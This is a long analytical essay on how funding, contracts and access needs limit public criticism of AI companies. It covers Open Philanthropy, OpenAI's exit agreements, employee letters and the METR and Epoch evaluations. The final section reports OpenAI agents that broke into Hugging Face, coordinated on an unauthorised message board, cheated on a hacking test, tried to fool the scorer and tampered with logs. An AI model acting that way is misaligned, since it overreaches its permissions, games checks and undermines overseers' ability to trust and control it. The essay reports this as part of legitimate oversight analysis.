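Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. In January 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He admitted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He defended OpenAI even though his family now had a financial interest in a competitor, which suggests that he meant what he said, but he was also defending his own decision.

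### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had written with colleagues. *Decoding Intentions* describes how governments and companies can use "costly signals" to convince others that they mean what they say about AI. These are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if they break their word. For example, a company might publicly commit to testing its models, or spend heavily on testing facilities.

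OpenAI appears in one of the paper's three case studies. It had released its GPT-4 model with a "system card" describing the model's risks. The paper says researchers received the card well, but that it was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had made competitors hurry, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had given up revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The paper credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

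The criticism was mild, but Altman took it badly. Futurism, summarising a New York Times report, describes an email in which he reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased some things better. The Daily Beast, also drawing on the Times, reports in *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* that Altman then tried to remove her from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that he did this by playing directors off against each other.

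Toner gives a harsher account. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman lied to other directors to push her out. She is an interested party, but hers is not the only evidence of Altman's anger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, testified under oath about the same weeks. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025) reports that he found Toner's article "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that he told Altman at least once that he supported removing her.

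Sutskever's reaction is informative because he soon helped to fire Altman. If even he thought a director should not publish such a paper, then Altman's response is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated critics outside its board. Many companies would object to a director who publicly praised a competitor.

The paper was probably not the main reason the board fired Altman. Toner says the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him, and that his campaign against her gave them another reason to distrust him. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a document that Sutskever prepared for the independent directors. The document opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and was not about the paper. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that management routinely left directors uninformed. Her best-known example is in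 the title of the Daily Journal's report, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

The directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. As board members they could dismiss the chief executive, which no outside critic could do, but they could not prevent his return.

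Toner's ties also made her criticism easier to dismiss. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder was married to Anthropic's president, and her paper praised Anthropic. During the crisis the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, and Sutskever testified that Toner was the director most in favour. Marketing AI Institute reports that she denied arranging a call between the two companies and disputed Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger.

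### Did criticism become acceptable after the break?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that Open Philanthropy stopped minding criticism of OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023 because it no longer had a relationship to protect. He offered this as an impression, and he was unhappy that Open Philanthropy would not fund his organisation. If he is right, criticism from Open Philanthropy and its grantees should have been rare before the crisis and increased soon afterwards.

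Open Philanthropy's own remarks before the break were mostly favourable, as in the 2017 page and Karnofsky's interview, with at least one exception. In 2021 its co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, publicly raised the possibility that worrying about AI risk had done harm by helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI. He did not endorse the idea but complained that he had not seen people grapple with it.

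Grantees could be far blunter. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which had taken Open Philanthropy's money, wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In 2022, a LessWrong post called *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* defended the company, and one critic replied that basically nobody held three of the five misconceptions. Toner was still on the board when she published her paper from a centre that Open Philanthropy funded. These examples are inconsistent with a rule that grantees had to keep quiet about OpenAI.

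There is, however, some evidence of voluntary restraint. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that complaints about OpenAI should be raised in private meetings, because its staff included friends from the same community who would feel attacked by public criticism, and future relations would suffer. Another participant had once held a similar view, but had since concluded that the field needed public discussion because it had no private forum that worked. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 wrote that former insiders with a poor opinion of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say. The commenter and the researcher were worried about their relations with OpenAI or their own position, and neither mentioned a funder.

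Organisations became more critical after the break. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy has long funded, used to advertise many kinds of job at OpenAI. In reply to a post titled *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, it said it now listed only security and direct safety roles there, because of "reduced confidence in OpenAI". It later devoted a podcast episode to OpenAI's attempt to loosen its nonprofit's control, and described the company's staff and investors as being in direct financial conflict with the nonprofit that owned it. Toner went on to lead CSET. When 80,000 Hours asked her about OpenAI's claim that a data centre in the United Arab Emirates was a win for democracy, she said it looked cynical to her.

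Some people thought this was still too little. The forum post *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?* asked why no leading figure or organisation in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Open Philanthropy grew up with, had formally disowned the company. Commenters answered that many individuals had, and that the movement has no body that speaks for it. The question suggests that the funder's relationship with OpenAI was not the only thing holding people back.

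The main difficulty is that OpenAI's behaviour changed too. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded his team. The same month, the press revealed that under OpenAI's exit contracts, departing staff who criticised it could lose their shares. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes former employees' objections to the company's later plan to restructure, including that no court had ever held a company of the proposed type liable for neglecting its public mission. People who had trusted OpenAI had new reasons to stop. McCauley, for example, said in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that she had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined the board in 2018.

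The timing slightly favours the view that people were reacting to OpenAI's conduct, rather than speaking freely because the relationship had ended. They should have been free to speak from November 2023, but 80,000 Hours said it had tightened its listings after "the news stories a month ago", meaning the revelations of spring 2024, about half a year later. Toner and McCauley's article also appeared in May 2024, although they could hardly have written it while they were directors, whatever they thought.

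The effect of ending the relationship is hard to isolate, because the same event made public that OpenAI's own directors did not trust its chief executive. A better test would compare Open Philanthropy's grantees with critics who never had its money. If both groups became harsher at the same time and to the same degree, the funder's relationship with OpenAI probably made little difference. On present evidence, Habryka may be right that organisations, as opposed to individuals, found it easier to criticise OpenAI under their own names after the break. The stronger claim that grantees kept quiet until the relationship ended is wrong.

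### The subpoenas of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI put pressure on its critics. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven recipients that October, including the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Encode, a small watchdog called the Midas Project, and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity.

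OpenAI's demands covered much more than Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53, a California law that makes AI developers publish their safety practices. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring.

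OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who funded such groups and whether they were coordinating with him. This is a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed to know which journalists the Midas Project had talked to. Johnston said that Musk did not fund his group. Calvin said OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext for intimidation. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small charity has to spend money and staff time to answer a broad subpoena. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted the jury's verdict in 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims.

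The best-known recipients kept speaking publicly. Calvin and Johnston described their subpoenas in public, which brought OpenAI more criticism than it had faced from them before. Encode and the Future of Life Institute both signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. But a group that decided to avoid the subject after seeing what happened to Encode would have had no reason to announce it. The groups that spoke up were also campaigners, who do not need OpenAI's models or cooperation for their work.

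## What AI company staff and former staff say in public

Employees depend on an AI company more directly than any nonprofit does. The company pays them, its shares may make up most of their wealth, and their contracts limit what they can reveal. They also know the most about its models, and many have worked for AI safety organisations or will later. If dependence keeps people quiet, the effect should be easiest to find among them, and some of the evidence is in written documents.

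### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

The secrecy bound the staff and also misled outsiders. When few former employees criticise a company, people may reasonably conclude that there is little to complain about, unless they know that those employees stood to lose a great deal of money by complaining.

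Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, although he expected to lose equity that he estimated was worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Within days of reports about the agreement, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. One observer guessed that this exception mainly concerned the people who left to found Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's founders may still not be free to criticise OpenAI.

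If the clause had been stopping people from making serious accusations, those accusations should have come out once OpenAI withdrew it. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped to organise a public letter from current and former staff of AI companies. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint in the press coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The clause may therefore have suppressed less than people feared. However, The Hill quotes the letter's signatories as also objecting to "broad confidentiality agreements". OpenAI had not withdrawn those, and former employees who can criticise the company but can't reveal their evidence will often have little to say.

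### The dispute over Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic had used similar clauses but did not say so when the OpenAI story broke. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that summer that, based on private information, he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included such clauses by default in severance agreements, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June, had never tied them to vested equity, and would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern.

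The argument then moved to McCandlish's statement that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie". Neel Nanda, a researcher, said the agreement he had signed explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence, though he allowed that McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic replied that it was not denying it had offered secret agreements, and that everyone was now free to talk about them.

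Nanda could say this only because Anthropic had released him. His account is unusually direct evidence that a contract kept a true and relevant fact from the public.

Anthropic's version was much less coercive than OpenAI's. One commenter who ran a startup had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained the same two clauses. An employee who turned down such a deal would typically lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, not shares they already owned. Anthropic also did not ask everyone to sign. A researcher who left in June 2023 said he never received such an offer.

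### Legal protection

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most capable models may not use contracts or other means to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, and may not punish them for doing so. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

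SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they go to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover interviews or social media posts, so regulators may learn more than they used to without the public learning more.

Internal channels also have a weakness, because somebody senior has to read the complaints. In 2024 Anthropic already had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy. An employee said that reports went to McCandlish by default, or to Daniela Amodei on the board if the person reporting did not trust him. Someone worried about the conduct of the chief executive, who is her brother, might well have hesitated. The employee agreed that this could be awkward and said he would suggest adding another director.

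### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies jointly published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

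That day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

So 267 people supported the statement but did not want their names on it. The list doesn't show why. Some may have feared their managers, and others online abuse, visa trouble or the opinion of a future employer. The figure also doesn't measure how many people kept quiet, because it leaves out anyone too nervous to sign even anonymously, as well as everyone who disagreed or never saw the statement. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes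 a rough estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

Fear of the employer does not explain the differences between companies well. Anthropic's staff withheld their names more often than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and the company endorsed it by the next day. Perhaps the cause was so popular at Anthropic that people who would not normally sign anything signed anonymously.

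The variation in anonymity between letters is better evidence. The June 2024 letter criticised the signatories' own employers, and six of its 13 signatories were anonymous. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Anthropic had already rejected. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers verified signatures but let people stay anonymous. Axisignal's *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff* reports that about half did. Only a quarter of signatories were anonymous on "Pacing the Frontier", which addressed the government and was also signed by executives. We would expect this pattern if staff feel less safe opposing their own company. But three letters are a small sample, and people who signed the February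 one may have been more worried about the government than about Google.

The wording was mild enough for people with very different opinions to sign. Among the 70 who added comments, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt to pace development could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well prepared.

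The statement does not mention extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of "softpedaling", and objected in particular to the opening line's claim that a better future "is not guaranteed". thezvi agreed that the text was milder than the situation deserved, but thought its ambiguity was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. Outsiders usually can't see a candour gap like this one, but here they can by reading the comments alongside the text. The gap need not come from fear, since any text that Carroll and Sawyer could both sign would have left out some of what Carroll believes.

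Some signatories hoped to correct the kind of mistake Kuran described, in which people underestimate how many others share their view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought a slowdown would become possible once people at every company, and in China, could see that the others wanted one too.

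### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Politicians in both main US parties responded within days. Coxon had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

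Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however.

But the case is weak evidence that staff were hiding anything. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would have to cut corners later. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he also acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

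Replies from people who still worked at Anthropic are more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, that more senior employees are generally more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

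These posts are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies simply silence their staff. All three researchers posted under their own names to a huge audience while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. SB 53 does not cover public posts, so the researchers were relying on the company to tolerate the posts or to see that punishing them would look terrible.

However, Hubinger and Marks were taking less of a risk than Coxon's accusation might suggest. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company that takes the danger most seriously, so an employee who says that AI might kill everyone is not contradicting it. Sceptics regard such warnings as a way of making its products sound powerful. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he added that he believed the company was "trying its best", in a part of his post that Newport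 quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Marks blamed commercial incentives and the race between companies, and wrote about AI developers in general. Neither repeated the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

Current staff may have held back from criticising their employer. But they would sound more loyal than former staff even if everyone said exactly what they thought, because people who decide that a company is irresponsible tend to leave it, as Coxon did.

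Speaking publicly has been harder at some other companies. Lichtenberg recalls that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI.

### Carlsmith's account of the pressures

Joe Carlsmith wrote about these pressures in November 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy and shortly before starting at Anthropic. He said one of his main doubts about the job had been that he might be less able to tell the public what he thought, so he agreed terms in advance. Anthropic would have to approve anything he wrote about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He could publish anything else without approval, including on AI, provided he made clear he was speaking only for himself. He would also keep the company's communications staff informally updated.

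He did not think these terms solved the problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he expected social pressure to restrain him in ways that written rules would not. He also expected readers to treat his opinions differently once he worked for an AI company, which might make him less inclined to give them. He would be busy and would know things he could not repeat. He worried that working among people who thought alike could change his own opinions, though he did not want to promise in advance never to agree with them.

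Carlsmith discloses at the top of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the staff asked for changes without seeing the draft. In the published post, he still wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

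Carlsmith published all this before his first day, so what he has written since is a better test of how freely he can speak as an employee. In March 2026, four months into the job, he published an essay on restraining AI development for the sake of safety, and in July he linked to it in his comment on "Pacing the Frontier". He evidently remained free to argue for slowing down the whole industry. Criticism of a particular decision by Anthropic would be a harder test. He had said that he would not feel obliged to defend the company's conduct, or to speak up whenever he disagreed with it.

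One reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares when his job might require him to judge whether Claude was safe to train further or release. He had already said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value, but that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. Freedom to publish does not remove that risk, because the shares could affect his conclusions before he writes anything.

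## Outside evaluators who need the companies' permission

Employees of an AI company need its permission to talk about much of what they see at work. Outside evaluators can say what they like about a company, but they need its permission to see anything the public can't. An evaluator therefore has less reason than Carlsmith to worry about a share price, and more reason to worry about whether the company will grant access again.

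### How the bargain works

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that AI companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily. The company picks the evaluator and decides how long the work will last, which models and documents the evaluator may see, and which events or questions are in scope. These terms vary widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only one internal document to work from, while other METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that year.

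The company usually reads the evaluator's text before publication, and it may have the right to cut passages or block publication. Afterwards it decides whether to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models can't carry on without access to new ones, so the company can influence what the evaluator publishes without making any threats.

Much of this is hidden from the public. METR (2026) sorts information about company access, its relationships with companies and its own funding into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Companies would be unlikely to give evaluators access without such rules. But if a company cut an evaluation short or quietly stopped inviting an evaluator, the public might never hear about it.

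Evaluators may leave something out because a contract forbids them to say it or because they prefer not to, but only the contract leaves a written record. The best sign of an evaluator's independence is a statement that is unwelcome to the company.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. The same day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Until then the public had not known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the new line did not mention that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions.

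A LessWrong user complained about this in January 2025, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised on the forum. He said Epoch's contract had forbidden it to disclose who was paying, or what OpenAI could see, until around the launch of o3. He wrote that, in hindsight, Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to inform the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was funding the work, without naming the company. It could have told all of them that much. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, reported that six significant contributors had not known OpenAI would get access that other companies lacked. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

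The secrecy mattered because a test score means little if the model was trained on the answers. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch was holding back some problems that OpenAI had not seen. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But anyone who read about o3's score in December had no reason to ask whether such an agreement existed or was in writing.

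Once Epoch could speak, its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test, using a set of held-back problems that it was still developing. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored only about 10 per cent, and published the result even though it embarrassed OpenAI, which was paying for the benchmark. Epoch pointed out innocent explanations for the gap, such as OpenAI's use of more computing power and a different selection of problems. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December.

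The FrontierMath case is strong evidence that a company's terms can keep an important fact from the public, because Epoch admitted that this happened. It is much weaker evidence that Epoch skewed its results in OpenAI's favour, because the missing fact was about Epoch's relationship with OpenAI, and Epoch's later measurements made OpenAI look worse.

### Who pays METR

Published accounts disagree about METR's funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It lists pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, but not Coefficient Giving. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic. METR is therefore not wholly separate from Anthropic's investors. It raised commitments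 of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page.

The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces another indirect link. He writes that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but says he can't prove it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a more favourable account of the same history, reporting that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR has deliberately diversified its funding since.

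Bass (2026) goes much further, claiming that METR is on Anthropic's payroll as part of an "Anthropic Network" that depends on Good Ventures' Anthropic shares. METR's statement contradicts the payroll claim. Indirect funding from a donor who owns shares in a company is a conflict of interest, but a much weaker one than a salary from that company.

METR takes free tokens from the companies, and Gyges argues that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars does not make it independent. He has a point, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. But with $71 million in new commitments, it could presumably pay for much of its use of public models. It can't buy access to unreleased models, so the need for permission probably gives the companies more influence over METR than free tokens do.

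Gyges also quotes a disclosure in which METR said that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted company staff. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, which lets readers treat its claims with more caution but doesn't tell them how much caution is needed.

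### What METR may publish

For its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this in the report. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about matters METR could not easily test itself. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but they know at least roughly what was removed.

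METR has since accepted different terms from different companies. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. Four other publications show that the formal terms predict little about what a company will remove.

| Publication | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
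|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, some context |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact information | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto it | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

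Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some points and made minor wording changes, but kept their conclusions. They had seen little beyond the document under review, so they had little confidential information to reveal. Anthropic cut far more in November, when METR had been given much greater access. Better access can therefore make an evaluator more confident in its opinion while the public sees less of the evidence for it.

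METR has criticised Anthropic in these reviews. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence.

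METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the research in question. It also wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both addresses one of the main worries about company review, that outsiders can't compare the final wording with what the evaluator first wrote.

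Anthropic did not drop METR after this, and by August METR's staff were working in Anthropic's offices. This contradicts the simplest version of the access theory, in which a company stops inviting an evaluator that criticises it. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, because METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion and criticised the argument for it. A company can fix an argument by rewriting it, but it would find it much harder to tolerate an evaluator that announced its latest model was too dangerous to use.

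### The assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff in Anthropic's offices, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

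METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

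METR said that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". That is plausible, since a rival could copy a method that doubled the speed of research, but the redactions could also hide something embarrassing. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several reasonable interpretations, so another expert who saw it might well have reached a different figure.

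The redactions also make METR's figure closer to an expert's opinion, because readers can't see the evidence behind it. In Morris's model, an adviser who can prove what she saw has little to fear from telling the truth. METR can't show that proof, so people who distrust it can more easily dismiss its figure.

METR nevertheless used its access to correct Anthropic. Anthropic had written in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up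 by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess but left out its doubts, which pointed towards a more alarming figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR published these criticisms while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic apparently let METR describe the private wording, though it could have redacted it.

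As in May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. It may have agreed each time because the risk was in fact low. No one yet knows what METR would publish, or what Anthropic would let it publish, if the two disagreed about the level of risk.

### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI commissioned outsiders to study what the agents had done. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, METR and Redwood Research carried out a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that the two groups published 91 pages on the same day that OpenAI published its 37.

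METR and Redwood worked as one small team, though Fortune called them two independent research firms, so the public got one outside opinion rather than two that agreed independently. The opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, names two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and one Redwood employee, Ryan Greenblatt, who was working under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's website now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff.

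OpenAI seems to have limited the investigation more through its scope than through redactions. The team wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. They also studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, and left it mainly to OpenAI to explain why its safeguards had failed. That focus is more comfortable for a company than an inquiry into its managers would be, whoever chose it.

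Their findings were still uncomfortable for OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises how about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The outside team quoted the agents' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's report contained almost none of it.

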